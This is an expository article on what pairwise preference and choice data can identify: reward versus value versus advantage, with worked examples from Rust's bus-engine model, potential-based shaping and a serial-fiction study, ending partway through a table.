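# What Pairwise Preference Data Can Identify: Reward, Value or Advantage

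## Rewards, values, choices and comparisons

Preference learning means inferring what people want from which of two options they choose. For example, a person reads two chatbot answers and marks the better one. From many thousands of these comparisons, a statistician can fit a number to each answer so that answers with higher numbers tend to win. Psychologists and statisticians were analysing such data by the 1920s. Economists later applied the same mathematics to consumer choice, and AI developers now use it to train language models. People call the number a score, a utility or a reward, often as if these terms meant the same thing.

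When a rater prefers answer A to answer B, the score fitted to that judgement could measure either how good the answer is or how well things will go after it. The two hardly differ for a question about a capital city, but they can rank responses in opposite orders when an assistant can either guess at a repair or first ask what is wrong. A developer who mistakes one for the other may train the wrong habit.

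### Reward, value and advantage

The usual way to make the question exact is a Markov decision process, a model of someone acting step by step in a world that responds partly by chance. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build one from a set of states s, a set of actions a and three further ingredients. A transition rule p(s'|s,a) gives the probability of landing in state s' after taking action a in state s. The reward r(s,a) is the payoff of that single step. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on a payoff one step later relative to the same payoff now. ("Markov" means that the current state already holds everything about the past that helps to predict what comes next.)

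From these come three quantities that look forward. The value V(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state s onward, here for an agent that acts as well as it can. Q(s,a) is the same sum after a given first action:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · (the average of V(s') over the possible next states)

The advantage A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s) is the value of taking action a in state s minus the value of the state. For an optimal agent, it is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one.

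Suppose a user tells a help-desk assistant that a printer has stopped working, and the conversation lasts three exchanges. If the assistant guesses at a fix, the user is pleased at once (a reward of 4), but the fix fails and the next two exchanges are worth 1 each. If it asks a question first, it earns nothing, then 1, then 10 when the printer finally works. With γ = 0.9:

| First reply | Rewards at steps 1, 2, 3 | Q | Advantage |
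|---|---|---|---|
| Guess at a fix | 4, 1, 1 | 4 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 5.71 | −3.29 |
| Ask a question | 0, 1, 10 | 0 + 0.9 + 8.1 = 9.00 | 0 |

Guessing scores 4 higher than asking on reward, but asking scores 3.29 higher on both Q and advantage. The Q and advantage margins are equal because both actions start from the same state, so subtracting V(s) from each leaves the difference unchanged. A comparison between two actions in one state can therefore never distinguish Q from advantage. It can distinguish either of them from reward, provided one knows which of them the rater had in mind.

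Patience matters too. At γ = 0.5 the sums become 4.75 for guessing and 3.00 for asking, and guessing is now the better action, though no reward has changed. (The two tie at γ = 2/3.)

Economists use the same objects but call reward flow utility and Q the choice-specific value function. The two fields differ more in how they approach these objects than in the mathematics. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026), an engineer typically writes down the reward and looks for the best behaviour, while an economist observes the behaviour and has to recover the utility. The engineer may also tune γ for convenience, whereas the economist treats it as a fact about how patient a person is.

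### What unlimited data would settle

An attempt to recover a utility from behaviour can fail because there are too few observations, or because even infinitely many would not determine the utility. Economists call the second an identification problem. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, separated the two by supposing that the analyst knows the probability distribution behind the data perfectly, and then asking what remains unknown.

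Koopmans's running example is a market in which demand relates quantity to price along one line and supply along another. Both lines shift at random, and the analyst sees only the points where they cross. Koopmans imagines a prankster who knows the true equations, adds two thirds of the demand equation to one third of the supply equation, and presents the sum as "demand". Every price and quantity that satisfies both true equations also satisfies the fake one, so no amount of data can expose the prankster as long as the slopes have the expected signs.

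Suppose rainfall affects supply but has no direct effect on demand. Any mixture of the supply and demand equations then includes rainfall, so it can't be mistaken for the demand curve. Telling them apart took a new variable and an assumption about it; more data on prices and quantities would not have helped. The result depends on that assumption. If rainfall in fact has no effect on supply, a mixture could again be mistaken for the demand curve.

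Econometricians now call two objectives observationally equivalent when they predict exactly the same data. A quantity is identified when, given the data and the assumptions, no two different values of it are observationally equivalent. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) places identification logically before estimation, because no estimator can converge on a value that even the full distribution of the data does not determine. Identification can also be partial. In another of Koopmans's examples, the data determine the relative weight of this year's and last year's income in demand but do not constrain the effect of price.

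When several objectives are observationally equivalent, an analyst who wants a single answer has to pick one by assumption. This assumption is a normalization. Lewbel calls a normalization "free" if nothing of interest depends on it, so whether it is free depends on how someone plans to use the answer.

### The logit model and its two free choices

The workhorse for comparisons is the static logit model, "static" because nothing in it unfolds over time. Give each item a utility u. At the moment of judging, a random disturbance gets added to each utility, and the rater picks the larger total. If the disturbances are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with scale τ, then their difference follows the logistic curve, and

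P(A preferred to B) = logistic((u(A) − u(B))/τ), where logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

When τ = 1, this becomes the familiar form P = logistic(u(A) − u(B)). The probability of choosing A over B is 50% when the utility gap is 0, 73% when it is 1, and 88% when it is 2.

In the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted probability that A wins depends only on the difference between the two items' utilities. Utilities of 1 and 0 predict that A wins 73% of the time, and so do 101 and 100. A hundred comparisons estimate that 73% with a standard error of about four percentage points, and ten thousand reduce it to less than half a point. More comparisons shrink this estimation error, but they can't show whether the true utilities are (1, 0) or (101, 100). *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that the usual fix is to make the utilities sum to zero or to set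 one reference item's utility to zero.

Comparisons also leave the scale of the reward undetermined. A reward gap of 1 with noise of scale 1 and a gap of 10 with noise of scale 10 both give a 73% chance of choosing the higher-reward answer, so the data cannot distinguish a small difference judged precisely from a large one judged noisily. Most reward models set the noise scale to 1, often as an unstated assumption; *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) states it explicitly. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which scores answers as a weighted sum of several rewards, instead makes the weights sum to one and estimates the noise scale. That works only if the compared answers differ in enough independent ways. If two qualities always rise and fall together in the data, no number of comparisons will separate their weights.

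Neither normalization affects how answers are ranked or how the next comparison is predicted. Lewbel gives a case where the scale does matter. If a survey asks people whether they would pay more than a stated price for a product, the utility is an amount in dollars, so rescaling it gives the wrong amount. Setting one option's utility to zero is harmless in one-off choices, but in dynamic choice it restricts preferences.

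Comparisons leave just one free constant in the scores only if they link all the items, directly or through a chain. If the items fall into separate groups with no comparisons between them, each group has its own free constant. This matters for chatbots because raters normally compare two answers to the same prompt, so adding any function of the prompt to the score changes no predicted preference. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that when comparisons stay inside one domain, such as coding, they provide no basis for comparing scores across domains. A single neural network still produces an overall score level for every prompt, but the raters' comparisons don't determine that level. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on fresh comparisons, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to, rather than reading its raw score as an absolute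 utility.

Even when comparisons link all the items, there can be too few to estimate their utilities. If A wins all ten of its contests, its best-fitting utility is infinite. Fang and colleagues cite a 1957 theorem that gives the condition for avoiding this: however the items are split into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other. More data will usually solve this problem, but will never determine a free constant.

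Even so, the data identify more than a ranking. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time, the gap between B and C is twice the gap between A and B. This ratio is the same for any choice of zero and scale, just as ratios of temperature differences are the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit. The model also predicts that A beats C 95.3% of the time, which can be tested against data. However, the ratio depends on the assumed noise distribution. With normally distributed noise, the same two percentages give a ratio of about 1.9 and a prediction of 96.4%, and it takes thousands of comparisons to detect the difference.

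Some data fit no set of utilities. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, any set of utilities gets at least one pair wrong. Ten items have 45 pairwise probabilities, and the model has only nine free numbers to fit them, so the model is a strong assumption, though a routine one.

Ernst Zermelo used the formula in 1929 to rate the playing strength of competitors in a tournament, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalized it in 1952; machine-learning papers mostly call it the Bradley–Terry model. R. Duncan Luce reached the same form in 1959 from the axiom that the odds of choosing one item over another do not depend on what else is on offer. Critics object that a commuter who splits evenly between car and bus should not drive less because the company paints half its red buses blue, yet the axiom cuts the car's share from a half to a third. This objection has less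 force when only two items are offered at a time. In the 1970s Daniel McFadden derived the formula for economics from utilities with Gumbel disturbances, as above, and he interpreted the disturbance as whatever the chooser knows and the analyst does not observe. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) traces the probability that one answer beats another, which is central to language-model preference learning, back to this older work on paired comparisons.

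### From comparisons to a chatbot

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training chatbots, uses the logit model in three steps. Developers first collect comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a data set of people's judgements of language models. A person asks who the president of South Africa is, one model answers Jacob Zuma, another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source, and the person prefers the second answer. Next, the developers fit a score r(x,y) for answer y to prompt x, choosing the parameters that make the recorded preferences most probable under the logit formula. Finally, they adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher, with a penalty of weight β for moving away from the original model. The normalizations mostly don't matter at this last step, because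 adding a constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't change which answers are best, and doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

Liu and colleagues note that many of these methods treat each prompt as a separate one-step problem. The prompt is the state, the whole answer is the action, and no next state follows. In that setting Q equals r, and the advantage differs from r only by a constant for each prompt, which comparisons cannot detect. How good the answer is and how good things will be after it are then the same number, so it doesn't matter which one the rater meant. This follows from the one-step setup, not from evidence about what raters mean, and the setup doesn't fit the printer conversation, which continues after one reply.

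### Choosing for oneself and judging for others

Analysts fit the logistic curve to two kinds of data. In one, an agent makes choices for itself, like a commuter picking a route. In the other, a judge looks at two behaviours that somebody else produced and says which is better.

For the first kind, economists interpret u as Q, because they assume that an agent who lives with the consequences of its actions weighs them. Rawat and Rust explain that an optimal agent in a plain Markov decision process almost always has one best action in each state, so the model would predict that everybody in the same state does the same thing. This is not true in real data, so economists add to each action's reward a shock that the agent sees and the analyst does not. If the shocks are Gumbel draws that depend on the past only through the current state, the probability π(a|s) that an outside observer sees action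 a in state s is proportional to e^(Q(s,a)/τ). This is the logit with Q in place of u. Choices alone are not enough to recover r from differences in Q.

A judge can provide comparisons that an agent's choices cannot, because an experimenter can show a judge two behaviours that begin in different states, or mistakes that no competent agent would make. An agent's choices reveal only how it ranks the actions available in its current state. However, the source of the noise in a judge's data is less clear, since it may be inattention or disagreement between people. If half the raters prefer A 95% of the time and the other half prefer it 5% of the time, the pooled data show an even split, just as they would if every rater were indifferent. Fitting a separate set of utilities to each group raises another identification problem. Fang and colleagues report a proof that such mixtures are not identified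 in general, and a later result that mixtures of two groups almost always are, if there are at least five items and raters compare every pair.

The larger difference is that no theory of self-interest ties the judge's u to Q. Rawat makes the related point that learning from human feedback builds a score from judgements and then optimizes it, without trying to explain anyone's behaviour. The analyst has to decide what the score stands for. In the printer example, with the noise scale at 1, a rater who thinks ahead and judges by Q prefers the clarifying question 96% of the time. A developer who assumes that raters judge the immediate reward can fit that 96% perfectly, but will infer that the reward for asking is 3.29 higher than the reward for guessing, when it is actually 4 lower. For longer stretches of behaviour, researchers have used at least two different quantities as u: the summed reward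 of what the judge sees (its partial return) and how far its actions fall short of the best available (its regret).

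## Bus engine replacement and what observed choices reveal

Economists have worked out exactly how much can be inferred from the choices of an agent that chooses for itself. Their usual example is *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987), which models the decisions of Harold Zurcher, superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, for each bus, Zurcher could keep the engine and pay for ordinary maintenance, or replace it with one rebuilt in the company's workshop. A worn engine costs more to run and is more likely to break down with passengers aboard. A replacement cost about $7,500 to $9,500 at 1985 prices.

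Zurcher gave Rust the records of 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985, with monthly odometer readings and a diary of workshop visits. Rust estimated the model on 104 of the newer buses, which supplied 8,156 monthly observations. Across the whole fleet, engines lasted a little over 200,000 miles on average before Zurcher replaced them.

A replacement engine cost about a quarter more for the newest buses than for the 1975 ones, yet Zurcher replaced engines on the newest buses 57,600 miles sooner on average. Running costs presumably rose faster on the newest buses, but Rust had no data on running costs or breakdowns, so he had to infer the costs from Zurcher's replacement decisions.

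### Shocks that only the manager sees

Zurcher replaced one engine at 82,400 miles and another at 387,300, so he did not replace every engine at a fixed mileage threshold. That would have been the best policy if only mileage mattered.

Rust objected that adding a random error to the threshold rule would be inconsistent, because the model would then assume that Zurcher solves his problem perfectly and also that he departs from the solution at random. Rust instead put the randomness into the rewards, as shocks that only Zurcher sees. Each month there is one shock for keeping the engine and one for replacing it. A bad shock to keeping might be a failed component, and a good one might be a driver's report that the bus is running smoothly. A bad shock to replacing might be a workshop with no free bay. Zurcher then always takes the better action, but he looks erratic to anyone who has only the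 odometer readings.

Rust assumed that the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel (or extreme value) distribution with mean 0 and scale 1. He also assumed that this month's shocks don't help to predict next month's once the analyst knows the mileage. The second assumption is doubtful for buses, since a badly built bus will probably stay badly built. Rust tested it by checking whether last month's decision helped to predict this month's at a given mileage. It clearly did for the newer buses, but there was no strong evidence that it did for the 1975 buses.

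### The soft Bellman equation

Before the month's shocks arrive, the value of a state is the average of the best total that Zurcher will be able to get, that is, the average of the larger of Q(s,a) + shock(a) over the two actions. With Gumbel shocks this average has a simple formula:

V(s) = log Σₐ e^(Q(s,a))

This is the soft Bellman equation, with Q computed from r and V as before. The ordinary Bellman equation uses the maximum of Q instead of the log-sum. The log-sum behaves like a smoothed maximum. If both actions have Q = 0, then V = log 2, or about 0.69, because Zurcher can take whichever action has the better shock that month. If one action's Q is higher by 10, the shocks almost never change the decision, and V is barely above the larger Q.

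The choice probabilities are the logit in Q again, which machine-learning researchers call the softmax:

π(a|s) = e^(Q(s,a)) / Σ_b e^(Q(s,b)) = e^(Q(s,a) − V(s))

The soft Bellman equation defines V in terms of itself, but for γ below 1 it has exactly one solution, and repeated substitution converges to it. Rust divided mileage into 90 bands of 5,000 miles and used two nested loops. The outer loop set a replacement cost and a running-cost curve. The inner loop solved the soft Bellman equation for those values and computed the probability of Zurcher's actual decisions. The outer loop then adjusted the values to raise this probability. A single evaluation with the full data took about four minutes on an IBM PC.

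For the newer buses, the estimated cost of a replacement was 11.7 in units of the noise scale. We can't convert these units into money from choices alone, but Rust also had the actual replacement cost, $9,499, so one unit is about $810. On this conversion, monthly running costs rose by $3.75 for every 5,000 miles on the newer buses, compared with $1.70 on the 1975 buses. This difference would account for the early replacements.

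These figures rest on several assumptions besides the shocks. Rust set γ at 0.9999 because he could not estimate it precisely. He set the running cost of a new engine to zero, since choices reveal only how costs change with mileage. He also had to choose a shape for the cost curve. Statistical tests rejected none of the shapes he tried, but those shapes implied very different behaviour beyond 300,000 miles, where he had few observations. So he asked Zurcher which of the resulting replacement curves looked most like Zurcher's own practice. Zurcher picked the ones that level off at a 7 or 8% chance of replacement per month, and Rust adopted the cost curves that produced them. A later replication, *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, resolved discrepancies in how Rust and later archivists had processed the data, and the estimates changed only modestly.

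### The same formulas from maximum entropy

Machine-learning researchers derived these equations in a different way, through work on inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring a reward from behaviour. In the version that Brian Ziebart and colleagues published in 2010, the analyst lists some features of behaviour, such as the distance and the number of hills on a driver's route, and adds up their discounted totals in the demonstrations. Many policies would produce the same totals on average. The analyst picks the most random of them, the one with the greatest entropy, on the grounds that this choice adds the fewest assumptions beyond what the data require.

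Solving this problem produces a weight for each feature, and the weighted sum of the features acts as a reward. Rawat and Rust show that the resulting policy is the softmax above, with Q and V obeying the soft Bellman equation, and that fitting the weights by maximum likelihood gives the same answer. An earlier version of the method correctly predicted nearly 80% of the Pittsburgh taxi routes held out from the fitting.

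One state is enough to see where the softmax comes from. Let an agent choose its probabilities π(a) to maximize

Σₐ π(a) · Q(a) − Σₐ π(a) · log π(a)

The first term is the expected value and the second is the entropy. At the maximum, subject to the probabilities summing to one, Q(a) − log π(a) is the same for every action. Therefore π(a) is proportional to e^(Q(a)), and the maximum is log Σₐ e^(Q(a)), the soft V.

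The entropy term in Rust's model is the average shock to the action Zurcher chooses. When he chooses action a, its shock averages −log π(a|s). An action that he takes 5% of the time has an average shock of about 3 when he takes it, because he chooses it only when a large shock favours it. Averaging −log π(a|s) over the actions, weighted by their probabilities, gives the entropy. An agent with private information who never randomizes therefore produces the same data as an agent who likes randomness for its own sake, and no record of choices could tell them apart. Rawat and Rust find a liking for randomness hard to motivate, since it is not clear why anyone should care how random their own policy is.

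Two models that both use a softmax are not necessarily equivalent. An earlier method, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, puts the ordinary Q into the softmax, so the agent chooses noisily now but plans as if its later choices will be free of noise. This changes the choice probabilities, as the next example shows.

### A bus with two states

A simplified version of Rust's model has two mileage states, low and high, with γ = 0.9 and a noise scale of 1. Keeping the engine always leads to high mileage in the next period, and replacing it always leads to low mileage. Keeping the engine costs nothing at low mileage and 3 at high mileage, while replacing it costs 5 in either state.

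The soft Bellman equation becomes two equations in two unknowns:

V(low) = log( e^(0 + 0.9·V(high)) + e^(−5 + 0.9·V(low)) )

V(high) = log( e^(−3 + 0.9·V(high)) + e^(−5 + 0.9·V(low)) )

The solution is V(low) ≈ −20.32 and V(high) ≈ −22.64. The rest follows by substitution:

| State | Action | Reward | Q | Choice probability | Q − V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Keep | 0 | −20.37 | 0.949 | −0.05 |
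| Low | Replace | −5 | −23.29 | 0.051 | −2.97 |
| High | Keep | −3 | −23.37 | 0.479 | −0.74 |
| High | Replace | −5 | −23.29 | 0.521 | −0.65 |

At high mileage, keeping is 2 better on immediate reward, yet this manager replaces slightly more often than not, because a fresh engine also saves money next period. (With the ordinary Q inside the softmax, the probabilities of keeping would be 0.933 and 0.409.)

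The last column of the table gives the soft advantage. It differs a little from the ordinary advantage, which is zero for the best action. Here V includes the expected benefit of the shocks, so it is larger than every Q and all the advantages are negative.

### From choice probabilities back to values

Rust's calculation ran from rewards to probabilities, and had to solve the whole dynamic problem again for each proposed set of costs. Hotz and Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, showed that one can also run it backwards. Take the softmax formula for two actions a and b in the same state, divide one by the other, and take logarithms. The denominators cancel:

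log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)

The analyst can estimate the left side by counting how often managers take each action, without solving the Bellman equation or choosing a value for γ. If managers keep 94.9% of low-mileage engines, keeping is worth log(0.949/0.051), or about 2.92, more than replacing in that state.

Hotz and Miller proved more generally that, for any given shock distribution, choice probabilities determine the differences in value between actions. The analyst still has to assume a distribution, because the function that recovers these differences depends on it and is a difference of logarithms only in the Gumbel case. They used the method to study married couples' decisions about contraception and sterilization, with data from a 1975 fertility survey. They judged that solving the full model at each step would take too much computation for that problem.

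With a noise scale of 1, the softmax formula also gives log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), so the logarithm of a choice probability is the soft advantage. If the noise assumption is right, unlimited choice data therefore identify the advantage of each action in every state where the agent sometimes takes it.

Recovering the reward takes one more step, r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ · (the average of V(s')). This step requires the value of each state, which the data don't supply, because choices show only how actions compare within a state. Zurcher never chooses between having a low-mileage bus and having a high-mileage one. He can turn a high-mileage bus into a low-mileage one by replacing the engine, but the price of doing so is one of the unknowns.

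### Many rewards, one set of choices

Pick any function h that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · (the average of h(s')) − h(s)

When each action's outcome is certain, the new reward is r + γh(s') − h(s). The new reward produces exactly the same choice probabilities as the old one. *Identification and Anchors*, part of the documentation for the software package econirl, gives a short proof, which goes as follows in the notation used here.

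1. Guess that the new values are Ṽ(s) = V(s) − h(s).
2. Compute the new Q from this guess. The new reward contributes γ times the average of h(s'), the guessed values contribute minus the same amount, and the two cancel. What remains is Q̃(s,a) = Q(s,a) − h(s).
3. Put Q̃ into the log-sum. Every term contains the same factor e^(−h(s)), so the result is V(s) − h(s), which is the guess. Since the soft Bellman equation has only one solution, the guess is right.
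4. Within a state, every Q has moved by the same amount, −h(s). Differences in Q are unchanged, and so are the choice probabilities.

Along any path the agent takes, the discounted extras add up to −h(s₀). The first period adds γh(s₁) − h(s₀), the second adds γ²h(s₂) − γh(s₁), and so on, with each positive term canceling the next period's negative one. The total is the same whatever the agent does, so the extras give it no reason to act differently.

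In the bus example, let h(low) = 0 and h(high) = −10. Keeping an engine leads to high mileage, so its reward changes by 0.9 × (−10) = −9 in both states. Both actions at high mileage also gain 10. The rewards for keeping become −9 at low mileage and −2 at high mileage, and those for replacing become −5 and +5. Under these rewards, replacing a low-mileage engine gives an immediate reward 4 higher than keeping it, and replacing a high-mileage engine earns money. The manager still keeps 94.9% of low-mileage engines and 47.9% of high-mileage ones.

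No other kind of change to the reward leaves the choice probabilities the same. Suppose two rewards give the same choice probabilities. By the Hotz–Miller formula, their Q functions have the same differences between actions within each state, so the Q functions can differ only by an amount −h(s) that depends on the state. The two V functions differ by the same amount, and solving for the rewards gives the formula for r̃ above. If the discount factor, the transition rule and the noise distribution are known, and one reward fits a set of choices, then the rewards that fit those choices are exactly the ones the formula gives for some h.

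Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, credit a 1994 chapter by Rust with the general result that choice data do not identify dynamic discrete choice models. (A lemma in that chapter also covers the discount factor, as Abbring and Daljord (2018) note.) Magnac and Thesmar then specified exactly how much information is missing. Once the discount factor, the noise distribution, and the present and future payoffs of one reference action are fixed, exactly one set of utilities for the other actions fits the data. If any of these assumptions changes, a different set fits equally well.

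In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) started from a known reward and wanted to add bonuses that would help a machine learn faster. Such bonuses can backfire. In one well-known case, a simulated cyclist earned a bonus for moving towards its goal and lost nothing for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. To prevent this, the bonuses around any closed loop should add up to zero when there is no discounting, as lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain. Bonuses of the form γh(s') − h(s) meet that requirement, and Ng and colleagues proved that they never change which policies are optimal. They also proved that no other form guarantees this in every environment. They called the technique potential-based shaping, which is why people now call h a potential.

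Their theorem concerns an agent that always takes the best action, and such an agent reveals less than a noisy one does. Without shocks, the manager in the example would keep every low-mileage engine and replace every high-mileage one, whether replacement cost 5 or 4. With shocks, the lower cost changes his choice probabilities, so an analyst who knows the other rewards can detect it. Rust likewise noted that, without unobserved shocks, all the information about replacement in his bus data reduces to a single threshold, which can determine at most one parameter of the cost curve.

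### Counting what is missing

With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |S| × |A| unknown rewards. The choice probabilities in each state sum to one, so the data supply only |S| × (|A| − 1) independent equations. The shortfall is |S|, one number per state, which is exactly how many numbers are needed to specify h. This count assumes the transition rule is known. Rust estimated the rule from odometer readings and assumed that Zurcher expected the same monthly mileages that the buses actually recorded.

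With 90 mileage bands and two actions, Rust's model has 180 unknown rewards but only 90 equations. Rust assumed that a replacement costs the same at every mileage and that a new engine costs nothing to run, which leaves 90 unknowns even if the cost curve can take any shape. Fixing the payoff of one action in every state, called an anchor action, also leaves 90 unknowns. We can rule out the reward with −5 and +5 for replacing if we know that engine prices don't depend on the old engine's mileage, but that knowledge comes from outside the choice data.

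The two-state bus has four rewards and two equations, so two facts about the rewards should be recoverable. Magnac and Thesmar show that these are the differences in discounted reward between two plans, one difference for each starting mileage. The first plan is to keep the engine now and replace it next period, and the second is to replace it in both periods. Both plans start in the same state and end with a low-mileage bus after two periods, so later rewards are the same. Starting from low mileage, the first plan earns 0 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4.5 and the second earns −5 + 0.9 × (−5) = −9.5, a difference of 5. From high mileage, the difference is 2.

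An analyst can compute both numbers from the choice probabilities once γ is known. For low mileage, the calculation is

log(0.949/0.051) + 0.9 × (log 0.521 − log 0.051) ≈ 2.92 + 2.08 = 5.00

The shaped reward gives the same difference of 5, since the plans' discounted totals are −9 + 0.9 × 5 = −4.5 and −5 + 0.9 × (−5) = −9.5. The potential h cancels because both plans start in the same state and end in the same state. If they ended in different states, the difference between their totals would depend on h.

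### The log-probability as a reward

An analyst can choose h(s) = V(s). The new reward is then r(s,a) + γ · (the average of V(s')) − V(s). This equals Q(s,a) − V(s), the soft advantage, which is also log π(a|s). So an analyst can use the logarithm of the observed choice frequencies as the reward and fit the data perfectly. Rawat and Rust call this the trivial estimator.

The reward r̃(s,a) = log π(a|s) reproduces the policy π. If Ṽ = 0 in every state, then Q̃(s,a) = log π(a|s). The log-sum-exp of these values is the logarithm of the summed probabilities, log 1 = 0, which matches the assumed Ṽ, and their softmax is π. Because every future value is zero, γ has no effect, so the same reward fits whatever discount factor the analyst assumes.

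| | Original reward | Shaped reward, h(high) = −10 | log π as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep at low mileage | 0 | −9 | −0.05 |
| Replace at low mileage | −5 | −5 | −2.97 |
| Keep at high mileage | −3 | −2 | −0.74 |
| Replace at high mileage | −5 | +5 | −0.65 |
| V(low) | −20.32 | −20.32 | 0 |
| V(high) | −22.64 | −12.64 | 0 |
| Probability of keeping, low | 0.949 | 0.949 | 0.949 |
| Probability of keeping, high | 0.479 | 0.479 | 0.479 |

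Model fit therefore won't reveal whether someone has mistaken the advantage for the reward. The three rewards can give different predictions once the effects of an action change, and they value the same bus differently even without any change. Under the original reward, a low-mileage bus is worth 2.3 units more to the company than a high-mileage one. The difference is zero under the log-probabilities and −7.7 under the shaped reward, which would mean the company should prefer the high-mileage bus.

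## Readers who can stop a serial and the use of a known payoff

Many rewards can fit the same set of choices, so an analyst who wants to pick one needs a fact about each state that the choices do not supply. In some markets, that fact can plausibly be the payoff from stopping. Someone reading a novel in instalments, for example, can stop at any point, and from then on the novel gives them no pleasure and costs them nothing, so their payoff is zero.

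Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026), in *Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content*, apply this idea to 15 months of reading and payment records from a platform for serialized fiction. At each episode a reader can pay to go on, wait for free access, or quit the series. Readers may well pay for a dull episode to reach a good one, so a purchase doesn't show how much they enjoyed the episode they bought.

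### What quitting reveals

Lee and colleagues assume that quitting has a payoff of zero at every episode. They also assume that it leads to an absorbing state, meaning one that the reader never leaves, with no further reward. Quitting therefore has Q = 0 + γ · 0 = 0 everywhere. Since the logarithm of a choice probability equals Q − V (with a noise scale of 1), it follows that

V(s) = −log π(quit|s)

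The share of readers who quit at an episode gives the value of having reached it, including everything still to come. If 25% quit, the value is 1.39, and if 10% quit, it is 2.30.

Suppose a serial has two episodes left, γ = 0.9 and, for simplicity, people either read or quit. Of the readers, 25% quit before the first of these episodes, and 10% of the rest quit before the second.

1. Before the last episode, the odds of reading are 9 to 1, so Q(read) = log 9 ≈ 2.20. Nothing follows, so this is also the episode's reward.
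2. Before the earlier episode, the odds are 3 to 1, so Q(read) = log 3 ≈ 1.10.
3. Reading it brings people to the last episode, which has a value of 2.30, or 2.07 after discounting.
4. The earlier episode's own reward is therefore 1.10 − 2.07 = −0.97.

Three quarters of readers get through the earlier episode even though the expense or boredom outweighs what they gain from it. An analyst who used the odds of reading to measure enjoyment would have scored it at +1.10. The estimated reward depends on the assumed value of γ. At γ = 0.5, the same data give a reward of −0.05.

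Real episodes are chapters of text, so there are far too many possible states to count quitters in each one. Lee and colleagues use neural networks instead, in an extension of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. In this method, one network learns to tell real readers' steps from those of a simulated reader, while the simulated reader learns to pass for a real one. The score for each step has the form

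f(s,a,s') = g(s,a) + γh(s') − h(s)

where g is meant to be the reward and h is a potential of the kind used in shaping. Once the simulated reader behaves like the real ones, the best score for a step is log π(a|s), the soft advantage. Many pairs of g and h add up to the same scores, and two anchors pick one pair. As econirl's *AIRL-Het* page sets out, the method fixes g(s,quit) at zero in every state and h at zero in the absorbing state. The score for quitting is then just −h(s). It must equal log π(quit|s), so h(s) has to be V(s), and subtraction gives g for reading.

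The study's estimates divide readers into groups, two of which, "Pay & Read" and "Wait & Read", account for most reading and nearly all purchases. According to Rawat and Rust, the study predicts that free access would help readers with a high willingness to pay get through weaker episodes, and could lead them to buy more later. That prediction depends on separating the reward of a weak episode from the value of what follows it.

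Assuming a payoff of zero for quitting is easier to defend than most assumptions of this type, but it could still be wrong. Suppose the earlier episode in the example ends on a cliffhanger, so that quitting there frustrates readers and has a payoff of −1. Setting Q(quit) = −1 before the last episode changes that episode's reward from 2.20 to 1.20 and the earlier one's from −0.97 to −0.07. The quit rates are the same in both cases. An analyst who assumed a payoff of zero would therefore mistake some of the readers' wish to avoid frustration for enjoyment of the last episode, and would conclude that they dislike the earlier episode when they are nearly indifferent to it.

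### The general recipe

An anchor action doesn't have to end anything. It only needs a known reward in each state, and people must take it at least occasionally in every state. If γ, the noise distribution and the transition rule are also known, the calculation goes as follows, with a₀ for the anchor:

1. Find the state values from V(s) = r(s,a₀) − log π(a₀|s) + γ · (the average of V(s') after a₀). There is one such equation per state, and for γ below 1 they have exactly one solution.
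2. Compute the anchor's Q from Q(s,a₀) = r(s,a₀) + γ · (the average of V(s') after a₀).
3. Get every other Q by adding log π(a|s) − log π(a₀|s), the Hotz–Miller difference.
4. Subtract the discounted value of the next state from each Q. What is left is the reward.

The equation in the first step is the usual equation for the value of always taking the anchor action, with an extra −log π(a₀|s) added each period. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that this term acts as the reward when the anchor's reward is zero. The term is large in states where people rarely choose the anchor, because they must have a better option there.

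In the two-state bus example, suppose the analyst knows that replacing an engine has a reward of −5. Replacement always leads to low mileage, and its log-probabilities are −2.97 at low mileage and −0.65 at high mileage. At low mileage, V(low) = −5 + 2.97 + 0.9 · V(low), so V(low) ≈ −20.32. At high mileage, V(high) = −5 + 0.65 + 0.9 · V(low) ≈ −22.64. Replacing has a Q of −23.29 in either state. Keeping a low-mileage engine is worth 2.92 more than replacing it, so its Q is −20.37, and subtracting the discounted value of the next state, 0.9 × (−22.64), leaves a reward of 0. The same steps give a reward of −3 for keeping a high-mileage engine, and both results match the rewards that generated the data.

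### A wrong anchor in the bus example

Now suppose the analyst doesn't know the cost of an engine and sets one action's reward to zero. The table shows the rewards the recipe returns for each choice of action, and those it returns if the analyst instead assumes that the two rewards in each state sum to zero. All four sets of rewards produce the same choice probabilities.

| | True rewards | Replacing set to 0 | Keeping set to 0 | Rewards sum to 0 |
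|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep at low mileage | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1.825 |
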